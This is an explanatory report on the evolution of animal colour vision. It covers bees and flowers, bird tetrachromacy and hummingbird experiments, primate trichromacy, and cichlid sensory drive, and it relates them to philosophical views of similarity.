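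The cluster of steps near 600 nanometres doesn't fit either, since bees without red receptors can't use it. It comes mostly from flowers that people see as pink or purple. Chittka and Menzel suggest that truly blue pigments are rare in plants, and that a pigment reflecting both blue and red may be an easier way for a flower to look blue to a bee.

Their result shows that flower colours and insect eyes fit each other well but, as they acknowledged, not which of them changed to produce the fit. Insects could have had these receptors before there were any flowers, because ultraviolet receptors are useful for finding open sky and green receptors suit a background of leaves.

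The insect family tree offers a way to decide whether bee colour vision or flower colour came first. If living insect groups that separated before flowers existed share the same receptor types, their common ancestor probably had them too. Chittka (1996), in *Does bee color vision predate the evolution of flower color?*, used this reasoning to conclude that bee colour vision came first. Briscoe and Chittka (2001) trace the combination of ultraviolet, blue and green receptors to the ancestor of all winged insects, in the Devonian period, which ended about 360 million years ago. Flowering plants appeared some 100 million years ago, according to Discover's *The Eyes of Bees*.

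They also list other animals with receptors very similar to the bee's: a beach-dwelling isopod (a crustacean related to woodlice), a nocturnal hawk moth and a freshwater bug. Even if some of these animals evolved their receptors independently, flowers can't explain the isopod's. The list is also a problem for the local-tuning view, at least as an account of receptors, because these animals have little in common in how they feed or where they live. A defender could reply that the tuning happens in the circuits behind the receptors. Chittka and colleagues looked for it there but couldn't settle the matter.

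The family tree doesn't rule out small later adjustments. Chittka and Menzel had allowed that flowers might have fine-tuned an old set of receptors. But Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues see no evidence of close coevolution. They describe the bee's receptors as evenly spread across the spectrum and as a good general-purpose system rather than one specialised for flowers.

### When the signal adapts to the eye

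In discussing how the fit arose, Chittka and Menzel contrast flowers with an earlier case, in which biologists calculated the best pair of receptors for telling leaves from forest litter. The calculated pair resembled the receptors of several forest animals, including grey squirrels and tree shrews. Any adaptation must have been in the animals' eyes, because a leaf gains nothing by looking different from litter to a squirrel.

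A plant gains by looking different from its neighbours to a bee. Bees tend to keep to one kind of flower while it provides enough food, and a bee that mistakes another species for that flower wastes the pollen it carries. Plants whose petals are easy for bees to distinguish should leave more offspring. Over many generations, flower colours will come to suit the eyes bees already had, producing the same match as if the eyes had adapted to the flowers.

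If this is right, plants on different continents should have evolved similar colours wherever their pollinators had similar receptors. Australian plants evolved in isolation for tens of millions of years, and Dyer and colleagues found in 2012 that the native flowers there also have colours that suit bees' ability to distinguish colours. Dyer and Garcia accordingly call the evolution of the fit "a one-sided story". The fit is loose, since flowers use only part of the range of colours that bees can distinguish, perhaps because plants can make only certain pigments.

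This makes flowers a poor test of the shared-structure view. Plant species are real groups whose members share many properties, and bees are good at separating them by colour. But selection has made the petals easy for bees to separate, so the bees' success is weak evidence that an animal's similarity space will pick out groups that don't benefit from being noticed. It also doesn't support local tuning of the bee's receptors, because the receptors evolved before the petal colours.

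Selection on signals can also make different species look alike. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues describe a South American plant, *Turnera sidoides pinnatifida*, that grows among various species of mallow. Its flower colour varies from place to place and resembles that of the local mallows. Both the *Turnera* and the mallows reward their visitors, and the *Turnera* gets more bee visits when it grows among the more common mallows.

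## Birds and colours with an ultraviolet component

Most birds have one more type of colour receptor than people or bees do. Vertebrates see colour with cones, the receptors that work in daylight. Cuthill, Partridge and Bennett (1999) report in *UV vision and its functions in birds* that the pigments in a starling's four types of cone absorb light best at 362 nanometres (ultraviolet), 449 (blue), 504 (green) and 563 (red). Ultraviolet light reaches a bird's cones, whereas the human lens absorbs it.

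Bird species differ most in the ultraviolet cone. In some, including starlings and zebra finches, its sensitivity peaks between 355 and 380 nanometres. In others, including chickens and pigeons, it peaks above 400 nanometres, in the violet, but the cone still responds to a good deal of ultraviolet.

Birds also have double cones, which are pairs of cells pressed together. These often make up 40–50% of the cones in the eye, but Zueva, Tsytsarev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SWS1 Cones*, associate them mainly with brightness and movement. Colour vision seems to depend on the four types of single cone.

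### Oil droplets and the tetrahedron

Light entering a bird's cone passes through an oil droplet before it reaches the pigment. The ultraviolet cone's droplet is transparent, but the droplets in the other single cones contain coloured compounds that block light below a wavelength suited to each cone's pigment. According to *Evolution, Development and Function of Vertebrate Cone Oil Droplets*, this filtering narrows the band of wavelengths each of these cones responds to, shifts its peak towards the red, and reduces its overlap with neighbouring cones. For example, *Exploring the visual system of the black grouse (Lyrurus tetrix)* calculates that the bird's filtered green and red cones peak at about 532 and 595 nanometres.

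Without its droplet, a red cone would absorb plenty of green light, and its signal would partly duplicate the green cone's. Models predict that reducing this overlap helps birds to tell natural objects apart and to recognise a colour when the light changes. However, the droplets also block some light, which makes the cones less sensitive. They can also make it harder to distinguish lights that each contain only a narrow band of wavelengths, because if such a light excites just one type of cone, there is no second signal to compare it with.

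To map colours as a bird sees them, researchers divide each cone type's response by the total of all four. The four shares add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth, and the map needs three dimensions. The shares would fit on a line with two cone types and in a triangle with three. With four, they fill a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Each corner represents a light that excites only one cone type. A light that produces 15% of the excitation in the ultraviolet cone and 85% in the red cone lies on the edge between those two corners, close to the red one. Greys and whites are in the centre, where each share is 25%. The map does not show brightness, because changing only the brightness leaves the shares unchanged.

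The tetrahedron is a receptor space, like Chittka's hexagon for bees. It assumes that the bird's brain compares the signals of all four cone types, but a bird could have four types without comparing all their signals. Cuthill and colleagues pointed out in 1999 that nobody had yet done the experiments needed to establish how many dimensions a bird's colour vision has.

### Colours missing from the rainbow

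Light of a single wavelength mostly excites one cone type or two neighbouring ones. As the wavelength increases, the light's position in the tetrahedron moves from the ultraviolet corner to the blue, then the green, then the red, roughly along three of the six edges. The other three edges join cone types that are not neighbours on the spectrum, and the colours there are nonspectral. *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors* (Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues, 2020) defines nonspectral colours as those that mainly excite cones sensitive to separate parts of the spectrum.

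People have one nonspectral colour, purple, which excites the blue and red cones but not the green ones between them. Bees also have one, ultraviolet+green. A bird could have five: purple, ultraviolet+green, ultraviolet+red, ultraviolet+yellow (which excites the ultraviolet, green and red cones) and ultraviolet+purple (ultraviolet, blue and red cones).

The standard way to test colour vision is to mix two lights and look for a single wavelength that the animal can't tell from the mixture. A person, for example, can't distinguish the right mixture of red and green light from pure yellow. This test doesn't work for nonspectral colours, because no single wavelength should match them. Stoddard and colleagues instead tested whether birds could distinguish a mixture from each of its components, as Daumer had done with honeybees in 1956.

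### The hummingbird experiments

The researchers tested wild broad-tailed hummingbirds in the Colorado mountains during three summers. They built two tubes, each containing an ultraviolet, a blue, a green and a red LED behind a screen that blended the light into one even colour. The tubes stood about a metre apart, one beside a saucer of sugar water and the other beside a saucer of plain water. When a bird arrived, an observer recorded which saucer it visited first. The team ran 19 experiments and recorded more than 6,000 visits. Six experiments checked the method, and 13 tested nonspectral colours.

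Hummingbirds quickly learn where food is, so the researchers swapped the two set-ups after every 25 visits or 15 minutes. They also ran experiments in which both tubes showed the same colour, because birds that were relying on smell or following one another would still have favoured the sugar. In 16 of the 19 experiments, they matched the two lights for brightness, as estimated from the double cones. Double cones respond too weakly to ultraviolet for this to work in the other three, so there the researchers matched how strongly the lights excited the ultraviolet cone.

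Most of the birds were unmarked, and new ones kept arriving, so the researchers couldn't calculate a score for each bird. They used a statistical model that assumed some visits came from newcomers choosing at random and the rest from experienced birds. The model estimated how often the experienced birds chose the rewarded colour, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When both lights were the same, the estimate was 0.58. The model didn't allow values below 0.5, so random variation could only push the estimate upwards, which makes 0.58 a fairer baseline than 0.5. For red against green, which the researchers expected to be easy, the estimate was 0.79.

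For the nonspectral colours, the average was 0.83, and no experiment fell below 0.71. The birds distinguished ultraviolet+red from ultraviolet and from red, ultraviolet+green from ultraviolet and from green, purple from blue and from red, and ultraviolet+yellow from yellow. In two further experiments, both lights were mixtures of the same two colours in different proportions. The birds told 75% ultraviolet with 22% red from 23% ultraviolet with 71% red, and 33% ultraviolet with 44% green from 59% ultraviolet with 27% green.

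Stoddard and colleagues calculated that the two ultraviolet+green mixtures excited the green cone about equally, so the birds could not have told them apart with that cone alone. The ultraviolet cone's response differed, but hummingbirds probably don't distinguish ultraviolet lights by intensity. The birds therefore probably compared the ultraviolet cone's signal with the green cone's, although the two cones are not neighbours in the spectrum.

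The red and ultraviolet+red lights are like the feather and the ink from the start of this report. A person would see both tubes as red, perhaps one dimmer than the other, while the hummingbirds learned which one meant sugar. This shows only that the birds can tell the two lights apart. Nobody trained a bird on ultraviolet+red and then tested whether it went to red or to ultraviolet when the original colour was missing, so the experiments don't show which of the two it finds more similar to ultraviolet+red.

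The experiments also don't show what the mixtures look like to a bird. Ultraviolet+green might be a blend in which the bird can pick out both parts, like two notes played together on a violin, or it might be a new colour that resembles neither. Stoddard and colleagues say they can't tell which. They also found signs that equal distances in the tetrahedron may not be equally noticeable. The birds distinguished pairs of colours near the ultraviolet–green edge more easily when the colours were further apart, but there was no clear trend along the ultraviolet–red edge.

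Researchers have found the gene for the ultraviolet cone's pigment in three distantly related groups of hummingbirds, but a later search of the Anna's hummingbird genome failed to find it. The search may have missed it, because some genes of this family are hard to sequence. If the gene is absent, another pigment must be detecting the ultraviolet. The data on the birds' choices would still be valid, but researchers would have to recalculate the colours' positions in the tetrahedron.

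### How common are these colours in nature?

Stoddard and colleagues also calculated where 965 plumage colours and 2,350 plant colours would lie in a hummingbird's tetrahedron. About 30% of the plumage colours and 35% of the plant colours counted as nonspectral. With human cones, the figures were 7% and 19%.

Part of this gap between birds and people comes from the definition, which ranks cone types by how strongly a colour excites them and counts the colour as nonspectral if the top two, or the top three, skip a cone type in the spectrum. If the rankings were random, two-thirds of colours would be nonspectral for an animal with four cone types, but only one-third for an animal with three. The definition alone could therefore account for a twofold difference between birds and people. The difference for plants is slightly smaller than that, but the difference for plumage is more than fourfold,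 which is too large for the definition alone to explain. The definition is also broad, since it includes near-greys that excite two non-adjacent cone types only slightly more than the others.

### Ultraviolet plumage and choosing a mate

Birds that can see these colours may use them to judge one another. In *Ultraviolet vision and mate choice in zebra finches*, Bennett, Cuthill and colleagues (1996) found that females preferred males whose plumage reflected ultraviolet to males whose ultraviolet reflection had been removed. In *Preferences for ultraviolet partners in the blue tit*, Hunt, Cuthill and colleagues (1999) gave both sexes a similar choice. Males significantly preferred females with their ultraviolet reflection intact. Females also tended to prefer males with theirs intact, but not significantly.

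Removing ultraviolet also removes light, however, so the altered bird may look dimmer as well as differently coloured. Ultraviolet seems to affect more than colour vision. Zueva and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding it to white light allowed chickens to see faster flicker, an ability that depends mainly on brightness. Bennett and colleagues concluded only that ultraviolet "probably contributes to hue perception". The blue tits had no preference when a bird of another species replaced the potential mate, so they weren't just drawn to the side with more ultraviolet, but they could still have been judging mates partly by brightness.

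A separate problem is that removing any part of the spectrum might make a bird less attractive. Hunt, Cuthill and colleagues (2001), in *Is the ultraviolet waveband a special communication channel in avian mate choice?*, used four filters on male zebra finches, each blocking roughly the band that one cone type detects. Females preferred males without ultraviolet or blue light to males without green or red, so losing ultraviolet reduced a male's appeal less than losing green or red did. This counts against the idea that ultraviolet matters more to these birds than other light. It doesn't settle the question of brightness, because double cones respond best to long wavelengths and a male without those wavelengths would look especially dim.

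Songbirds could use ultraviolet to signal to each other in secret, because most mammals that hunt birds probably can't see it. Hausmann, Arnold and colleagues (2003) compared plumage and sexual signalling across species and argued in *Ultraviolet signals in birds are special* that ultraviolet does have a special role. Stevens and Cuthill (2007) reviewed the evidence in *Hidden Messages* and mostly disagreed, pointing out that the main predators of songbirds are often birds of prey, which can see ultraviolet too. Birds also use ultraviolet when foraging. In *Ultraviolet cues affect the foraging behaviour of blue tits*, Church, Bennett and colleagues (1998) found that blue tits tended to find their first caterpillar sooner when ultraviolet was present. Cuthill and colleagues suggested that it may make no more sense to single out ultraviolet vision in birds than blue vision in people.

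Much of the research on ultraviolet signals concerns blue tits, and it has serious weaknesses. Parker (2013), in *What do we really know about the signalling role of plumage colour*, counted more than 1,200 statistical relationships involving blue tit plumage in 52 studies. He could have included about 1,000 of these in a combined analysis, but the studies did not give the strength and direction of over 400 of them. Researchers had also rarely tried to repeat important findings. The only highly robust result was that males reflect more ultraviolet and yellow light than females. Lucass, Iserbyt and colleagues (2016), in *Structural (UV) and carotenoid‐based plumage coloration*, followed blue tits near Antwerp for two years and found that the ultraviolet in a parent's crown predicted neither how many eggs the pair had nor how often either parent fed the chicks.

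Male and female blue tits look different in a way that people largely miss, and some experimental evidence suggests that the birds respond to this difference. It is much less certain whether a female sees one male as better than another because of his ultraviolet colouring.

### Older than birds

The common ancestors of vertebrates already had four types of cone pigment, according to Kanazawa, Goto and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in a Cone Opsin Repertoire Affect Color-Dependent Social Behavior in Medaka*. Birds and many fish kept all four, while mammals lost two. If so, birds did not evolve a fourth cone type to find fruit or judge feathers. Cuthill and colleagues therefore warn against explaining the origin of ultraviolet cones by the lives of birds, or even by life on land. Selection may still have preserved these cones in birds because they are useful, but a set of receptors shared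 by goldfish and starlings is hardly a recent adaptation to one way of life. The receptors of bees pose the same problem for the local-tuning view.

The details of birds' colour vision can vary more to suit each species. The cut-off wavelengths of the oil droplets differ between species in ways that researchers can relate to how the birds use their eyes, and small changes in the ultraviolet cone's pigment can move its peak sensitivity between ultraviolet and violet. If those shifts suited the birds' own signals, species whose cone peaks in the ultraviolet should have more ultraviolet in their plumage. *Deep learning image segmentation reveals patterns of UV reflectance evolution* found a link in that direction among perching birds, but it was uncertain and not statistically significant.

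Hummingbird plumage may have adapted to the birds' own eyes, as flowers seem to have adapted to the eyes of bees. *Hummingbird plumage color diversity exceeds the known gamut of all other birds* calculates that hummingbird feathers span a wider range of colours for the violet type of eye, which hummingbirds probably have, than for the ultraviolet type. It suggests that selection favoured feathers whose colours look especially strong to other hummingbirds.

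Owls are a better example of a way of life changing the receptors themselves. The species researchers have examined lack a working ultraviolet cone and have far more rods, the receptors for dim light, than cones.

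## Primates, fruit and young leaves

Most mammals are dichromats. Early mammals lost two of the four ancestral cone types, probably because they were active in dim light. *Horse vision through two lenses* describes more recent work on visual pigments suggesting that these animals were most active around dawn and dusk, rather than at night as biologists had long thought. This may explain why they kept two cone types instead of one. In living primates, one of these types is most sensitive at about 410 to 430 nanometres and the other somewhere between 530 and 560. An animal with only these two can tell blue from yellow but has trouble telling red from green.

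### How some primates gained a third cone

A cone's peak sensitivity depends on its opsin, the protein in its light-sensitive pigment. The gene for the longer-wavelength opsin is on the X chromosome. In an ancestor of the Old World monkeys and apes, including humans, a copying error put two copies of this gene on the same chromosome. The copies now produce different pigments, with peaks near 535 and 562 nanometres. *Color vision diversity and significance in primates* (Kawamura, 2016) attributes most of the difference to changes at three positions in the protein.

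Most New World monkeys, which live in Central and South America, have only one cone-pigment gene on the X chromosome, but it comes in several versions. A male has one X chromosome and therefore one version, so he is a dichromat. A female has two X chromosomes, and each of her cones uses only one of them. If she inherits two different versions, some of her cones contain one pigment and some the other, which makes her a trichromat.

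Squirrel monkeys have three versions of a visual pigment, with peak sensitivities at 536, 550 and 564 nanometres (Regan, Julliot and colleagues, 2001, *Fruits, foliage and the evolution of primate colour vision*). A population can therefore contain three kinds of dichromat and three kinds of trichromat. If the versions were equally common, two-thirds of females would inherit two different ones, and in behavioural tests about two-thirds of females were trichromats.

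Howler monkeys are an exception. Both sexes are trichromats because the gene has been duplicated, as it has in Old World monkeys. In howlers the duplicated DNA includes the region that switches the gene on, whereas Old World monkeys have only one such region for both copies. The two groups must therefore have acquired their second copy separately.

Primates already had nerve cells that could compare the new pigment's signal with the old one's. These cells, called midget ganglion cells, pick out fine detail by comparing one or a few cones with the cones around them. Once neighbouring cones contained different pigments, the same comparison could also carry information about colour, though some researchers think that a separate class of cells carries it. Regan and colleagues ask why no other forest mammals evolved trichromacy if it helps so much. Kawamura suggests that mammals with coarser vision,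 which lack midget ganglion cells, would have gained less from a third pigment.

### What a red fruit looks like among leaves

To find out what the third cone is good for, Regan and colleagues went to the rainforest of French Guiana and followed howlers, spider monkeys and tufted capuchins. They collected fruit from 90 plant species that the monkeys ate and leaves from 31 species. From the reflected light, they calculated how strongly each fruit and leaf would excite a monkey's short-, medium- and long-wavelength cones (S, M and L). They then worked out two colour signals:

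red–green signal = L / (L + M)

blue–yellow signal = S / (L + M)

Leaves varied a good deal in the second signal but very little in the first. Suppose a sunlit leaf gives an L of 54 and an M of 46, and a shaded leaf gives 27 and 23. The red–green signal is 0.54 for both. An orange fruit that gives 54 and 36 has a signal of 0.60, so it stands out from the leaves in sun or shade. A dichromat without the M cone gets an L of 54 from both the fruit and the sunlit leaf. It still has its S cone, but leaves excite that cone to such varying degrees that many fruits fall within their range. A dichromat may therefore group the fruit with the sunlit leaf, while a trichromat groups the two leaves together.

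Regan and colleagues also asked which pair of longer-wavelength pigments would make fruit stand out most. For many possible pairs, they divided the difference between fruit and leaves by the variation among the leaves. The monkeys' real pigments came close to the best result, but so did many other pairs, including some with peaks as much as 100 nanometres apart. The need to find fruit therefore can't explain why the real peaks are so close together. One likely reason is that an eye can focus only one wavelength at a time, so if the peaks were far apart, one set of cones would always receive a blurred image.

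### Fruit, leaves or faces?

The naturalist Grant Allen proposed in 1879 that fruits shaped the colour sense of birds and mammals, as flowers shaped that of insects. If he was right, fruits whose seeds primates spread should have colours that trichromats notice easily, and many do. Regan and colleagues found that fruits with a tough skin, juicy pulp and a few large seeds tend to be yellow, orange or red, even when they come from plant families that separated early in the history of flowering plants. The plants probably evolved these colours independently because monkeys noticed them.

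As with flowers and bees, though, this is evidence that the signal adapted to the eye, and it does little to explain why the eye changed. Such colours also attract other animals. In a study in Gabon that Regan and colleagues cite, primates ate 72 types of fruit, and birds, rodents, ruminants or elephants also ate 68 of them. *Which Fruit Traits Correlate Reliably With Sugar Content* (2026), which models fruit colours for a tamarin and a blue tit, notes that birds can also tell red from green.

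In *Ecological importance of trichromatic vision to primates* (2001), Nathaniel Dominy and Peter Lucas argued that trichromatic vision helps primates find young leaves. Young leaves in the tropics are often reddish, and they can keep a monkey alive when fruit is scarce. If the hypothesis is right, primates should choose leaves by their redness, and redder leaves should be better food. Dominy and Lucas tested this on four trichromatic species in Kibale Forest, Uganda, including chimpanzees and red colobus monkeys. The leaves the animals ate were redder than those they avoided, and redder leaves had more protein and were less tough. The fruits they ate did not differ in colour from those they left.

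Howlers also fit this hypothesis. They eat more leaves than any other New World monkey and evolved full trichromacy independently. TheScienceBreaker's *Howler monkeys* argues that colour vision helps them find reddish young leaves, and that they have less use for dichromacy because they seldom hunt camouflaged prey. But howlers in French Guiana get 25–50% of their diet from fruit, and a single lineage is weak evidence.

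Sumner and Mollon (2000), in *Catarrhine photopigments are optimized for detecting targets against a foliage background*, calculated that the pigments of Old World primates are optimal for finding either fruit or young leaves, so their tuning can't show which of the two they evolved for finding. They suit both because mature leaves vary so little in the red–green signal that anything else stands out against them, whether it is a fig, a young leaf or another monkey.

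Mark Changizi and colleagues suggested in 2006 that trichromacy evolved for seeing changes in skin colour. Blood changes colour with the amount of oxygen in it, and they calculated that the M and L cones are well suited to detecting this change through bare skin. Trichromats could then notice a flushed face or a female's fertile period. The hypothesis predicts that trichromatic primates should have more bare skin on their faces than other primates, and they do. In 2017, Neuroscience News reported a study in which human-type photoreceptors were better than other types of colour vision at detecting socially important changes of colour. However, both findings would also be expected if trichromacy evolved for finding food and red skin evolved later because other monkeys could see it.

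The bald uakari, a South American monkey, has a red face, but all the males should be dichromats, so they are poorly equipped to judge a rival's redness. Kawamura reports that the species has six versions of the opsin gene. If these were equally common, five out of six females would be trichromats and could still judge how red a face is.

### Two kinds of colour vision in one troop

White-faced capuchins in Costa Rica offer a more direct way to find out what a third cone is good for. *Trichromatic perception of flower colour improves resource detection among New World monkeys* (2018) reports that they have three versions of the gene, with peak sensitivities at 532, 543 and 561 nanometres. A bee and a bird differ in their brains, bodies and diets as well as their receptors, so it is hard to say which of these makes them choose differently. Two capuchin sisters in the same troop differ in little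 except their cones, and chance determines which of them is a trichromat, much as in a randomised experiment. All males are dichromats, and males and females also forage differently for other reasons, so researchers have to compare females with females or allow for sex in their analysis.

Several early field studies found no difference in how fast dichromatic and trichromatic capuchins fed, although trichromats had been expected to do better. *Importance of Achromatic Contrast in Short-Range Fruit Foraging of Primates* (2008) reported the same for wild spider monkeys. It suggested that this was because, at close range, the monkeys relied mostly on differences in brightness between fruit and leaves, which both types can see.

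Amanda Melin and her team then ran a much larger study, *Trichromacy increases fruit intake rates of wild capuchins (Cebus capucinus imitator)* (2017). They watched 72 monkeys over 14 months and recorded 19,043 feeding events on the fruit of 27 plant species. After accounting for plant species and the monkeys' ages, they found that trichromats ate conspicuously coloured fruits faster than dichromats did. This is good evidence that trichromacy gives an advantage, but only with some fruits and only after a monkey has reached the tree.

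The advantage may be greater at a distance, but this is hard to test because an observer can't tell when a monkey first notices a fruit. In simulations that Kawamura describes, trichromatic capuchins could distinguish 70–80% of the fruits in their diet from leaves, while dichromats could distinguish less than a third. The 2018 flower study also suggests an advantage at a distance, since trichromats fed more often in small patches of flowers, which are easy to miss.

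Dichromats, by contrast, have the advantage with camouflaged insects. Kawamura cites two field studies by Melin's team in which dichromatic capuchins were better at catching them, and similar results from tamarins. A trichromat can have both of a dichromat's cone types and one more, so her receptors should register almost any colour difference that his do. Her disadvantage seems to arise later, in how the visual system groups what it sees. Patches of green, orange and brown break up an insect's outline for a trichromat, while a dichromat hardly notices them and can pick out the shape. Regan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to find a patch of marks that differed in orientation from the marks around it. When the experimenters coloured the marks red and green at random, dichromats found the patch more easily than trichromats.

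How much this matters in the wild is less clear. In *Relative advantages of dichromatic and trichromatic color vision in camouflage breaking* (2017), Troscianko, Wilson-Aggarwal and colleagues objected that earlier work either couldn't rule out other ecological or social explanations or used unnatural stimuli. In their online games, people searched photographs for camouflaged birds and eggs, sometimes with the colours altered to simulate dichromacy. Players did better overall with full colour, although those with the altered colours learned to find eggs faster. In Costa Rica, researchers who compared only adult females found that dichromats and trichromats had similar nutrition but ate different invertebrates.

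Dichromats can also make up for poorer colour vision with their other senses. Melin, Nevo and colleagues (2019), in *Fruit scent and observer colour vision shape food-selection strategies*, studied 51 dichromatic and 24 trichromatic capuchins and found that the dichromats sniffed fruit more. *Anatomy and dietary specialization influence sensory behaviour among sympatric primates* (2022) found the same across three primate species, and also that dichromats bit into fruits and rejected them more often. But dichromats and trichromats were equally likely to eat a conspicuous fruit after investigating it.

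Evidence from these monkeys gives some support to both views of similarity. The advantage of a third cone depends on the task, as the local-tuning view requires, and more information about colour isn't always better. But each monkey's cones are determined by chance, not diet, so the comparison can't show that selection fits an animal's colour vision to its tasks. Monkeys with different colour vision often accept the same fruits, some relying more on colour and others more on smell, which is consistent with the shared-structure view.

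### Why trichromacy evolved and why it lasts

Selection seems to preserve the mixture of dichromats and trichromats. Kawamura reports genetic evidence that it maintains the different opsin versions in wild capuchins and spider monkeys. But 26 years of records on wild capuchins did not support the obvious explanation, that trichromatic females leave more offspring. These females showed no advantage in fertility, their own survival or their offspring's survival.

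The frequencies of the versions don't fit that explanation well either. If trichromacy were simply better, selection should make the versions equally common, because that produces the most trichromats. With three equally common versions, 67% of females would be trichromats, compared with 54% if the frequencies were 60%, 30% and 10%. But in capuchins and spider monkeys, the longest-wavelength version is the most common. That version gives dichromats the best blue–yellow vision, so selection may be acting on dichromats too. Other possibilities are that dichromats and trichromats specialise in different foods, that the rarer type has an advantage, or that a mixed troop finds more food for everyone.

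Old World primates show far less variation. Among 744 male long-tailed macaques, researchers found only three dichromats. Selection must be maintaining trichromacy in these species, but we can't infer from this why it first evolved. A third cone type could have spread because it helped monkeys find fruit, then lasted because it helped them survive on young leaves when fruit ran out. It could equally have happened the other way round, and red faces could have evolved later still.

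Dating the change would help, as it did with bees, but this is difficult because the M and L genes sit side by side and sometimes exchange stretches of DNA. These exchanges make the genes look more recently separated than they are. In humans, one stretch of 1,552 DNA letters that doesn't code for protein is identical in both genes.

Researchers could measure how colour vision affects an animal's reproduction today by altering its colour vision and counting its offspring. *Color vision improves foraging success and accelerates reproduction in a jumping spider* (2026) describes such experiments as "exceedingly rare" in any animal. They are practical in spiders, which breed quickly, but even 26 years of records were not enough to answer the question for capuchins.

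## Colour vision under water: fish and mantis shrimp

Under water, the colour of the light can change within a few metres, so closely related fish in the same lake may live in quite different light. Biologists can compare these fish to see whether each species' eyes have adapted to its own light.

Water and the particles in it absorb some wavelengths more than others, and the effect compounds with depth. Suppose each metre of a turbid lake removes 60% of the blue light that enters it and 30% of the red. At five metres, only 1% of the blue is left, compared with 17% of the red. A blue fish that stands out near the surface would look almost black at that depth, because there is hardly any blue light for it to reflect. Clear seawater has the opposite effect because water itself absorbs red light most strongly, so the light on deep reefs is mostly blue.

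The biologist John Endler proposed that such conditions shape senses, signals and behaviour together, a hypothesis called sensory drive. Selection first favours eyes that work well in the local light. These eyes detect some colours more easily than others, so males with those colours are more likely to attract a mate. According to *A genetically explicit model of speciation by sensory drive*, females may then evolve to prefer those colours. Two populations living in different light could develop such different preferences that they stop interbreeding and become separate species.

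### The cichlids of Lake Victoria

The best-known evidence comes from cichlids, a family of freshwater fish, in Lake Victoria in East Africa. *Pundamilia pundamilia* and *Pundamilia nyererei* live around the same rocky islands. *P. pundamilia* males are blue-grey, while *P. nyererei* males are red or orange along the back. Very similar pairs take their place at some islands, and "the blue species" and "the red species" here include those pairs too. Particles in the lake remove mostly short wavelengths, so the light gets redder with depth. The blue species stays in shallow water, while the red species also lives deeper.

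In 2008, Ole Seehausen and his colleagues linked these differences to the fishes' eyes. Eawag's summary of the study, *New species thanks to different ways of seeing* (2008), reports that females from deeper water had pigments more sensitive to red and tended to choose red males, while those from shallower water had pigments more sensitive to blue and tended to choose blue males. The difference is in the long-wavelength cone's opsin, which has two main versions. *Testing sensory drive speciation in cichlid fish* (Wright, van Eijk and colleagues, 2019) gives peak sensitivities of 544 nanometres for the P version, typical of the blue species, and 559 for the H version, typical of the red. The two proteins differ at only three positions.

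Several findings suggest that this is more than a coincidence. The DNA sequences indicate that selection, not chance, separated the two versions. *Divergent selection on opsins drives incipient speciation in Lake Victoria cichlids* reports a similar case in two genera of cichlids. Researchers made the pigments in the laboratory and confirmed that they suited the light where each population lived. Seehausen's team also compared islands, and found two distinct species where the water was fairly clear and the light changed gradually with depth, but mostly intermediate fish where the water was so turbid that the light changed sharply within a few metres. Sensory drive predicts this, because a fish that moves up and down through a steep gradient can't specialise in one kind of light.

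A correlation along a depth gradient still doesn't show what caused what. Food and predators can also change with depth, and either could affect which males survive or attract mates. The fish may also choose depths that suit their eyes, which Mameri, van Kammen and colleagues (2019) set out to test in *Visual adaptation and microhabitat choice in Lake Victoria cichlid fish*. A female of the red species also inherits many other genes along with her opsins, and one of those could make her prefer red males even if the opsins have no effect on her choice.

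Sensory drive doesn't seem to apply to cichlids everywhere. Smith, van Staaden and Carleton (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Role of Sensory Drive*, consider it implausible for Lake Malawi, where the shallows that hold the most species have bright light across a broad spectrum. This light puts little evolutionary pressure on the fishes' eyes, yet their visual systems vary widely. *Colour variation in cichlid fish* is more favourable to the idea, suggesting that blue and yellow may be common among Malawi cichlids because these colours stand out best in that light. However, it also notes that nobody had systematically compared light and male colour across cichlids.

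### Raising fish in different light

The best way to separate these explanations is to change the fish's eyes and see whether their preferences change too. This is possible in cichlids because the amount of each cone pigment they produce depends partly on the light they grow up in. Wright and colleagues bred fish from parents caught at Python Islands and split each brood between light resembling the shallows and light resembling the deeper water. To test a female, they put her in a tank between a blue male and a red male, both behind clear barriers, and recorded how she responded when each one courted her.

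In an earlier experiment, the team had found that females raised in "shallow" light preferred blue males, while those raised in "deep" light tended to prefer red ones. The eyes of fish raised in deep light also produced more of the long-wavelength opsin and less of a blue-sensitive one. But among the 25 females for which the researchers had measured both opsin levels and preference, opsin levels did not significantly predict which male a female favoured. The blue species also produced more long-wavelength opsin than the red species did, although its females usually prefer blue males.

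A female's version of the opsin gene predicted her preference somewhat better. In broad-spectrum light, females with two P copies favoured blue males and females with two H copies favoured red ones. In deep light, there was no difference. Sensory drive predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The effect was significant for only one of the two courtship displays, and all the females with two H copies belonged to the red species, so some other gene of that species could be responsible. Wright and colleagues point out that a female's species did not significantly predict her preference in the same analysis, which hints that the opsin gene itself matters. But a significant result for one factor and a non-significant one for another don't show that their effects differ. To settle the question, researchers would need to test many more females from crosses that separate the opsin gene from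 the rest of the species' genes.

Fish inherit their version of the opsin, but both genes and light affect how much of it they produce. In these experiments, the two species had different opsin levels even when they grew up under the same lamps, so part of that difference is inherited. The lighting also changed the levels, especially in the red species. At Python Islands, the red species lives from the surface down to five metres and the blue species no deeper than two, so the red species may benefit more from adjusting its opsin levels to the light.

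A biologist who simply caught fish at two depths and measured their opsins could therefore mistake the effects of growing up in different light for an inherited difference. Two fish with identical genes can have different receptor spaces if they grow up in different places. In such cases, selection has shaped how the eye adjusts to the light, and the fish inherit this disposition rather than a particular receptor space, as in the objection to Quine.

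Cichlids fit the local-tuning view better than bees do. Bees' receptors are older than flowers, whereas Lake Victoria's cichlids diversified within a few thousand years, and their opsins match the light they live in now. However, the opsins haven't been shown to match any difference in what the two species need to tell apart. The experiments also measured only preference, so they don't show which other colours look like blue to a female that prefers blue males. She may also see red males perfectly well.

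### Twelve receptor types

Mantis shrimp are marine crustaceans, and some species have 12 types of colour receptor, covering wavelengths from about 300 to 720 nanometres. A band of six rows of enlarged units runs across each eye, and four of these rows handle colour. Each of the four has three stacked layers of receptor cells, which gives the 12 types, and each layer filters the light that reaches the next. The other two rows detect the polarisation of light, the direction in which its waves vibrate. The band is narrow, so the animal scans a scene by sweeping its eyes across it.

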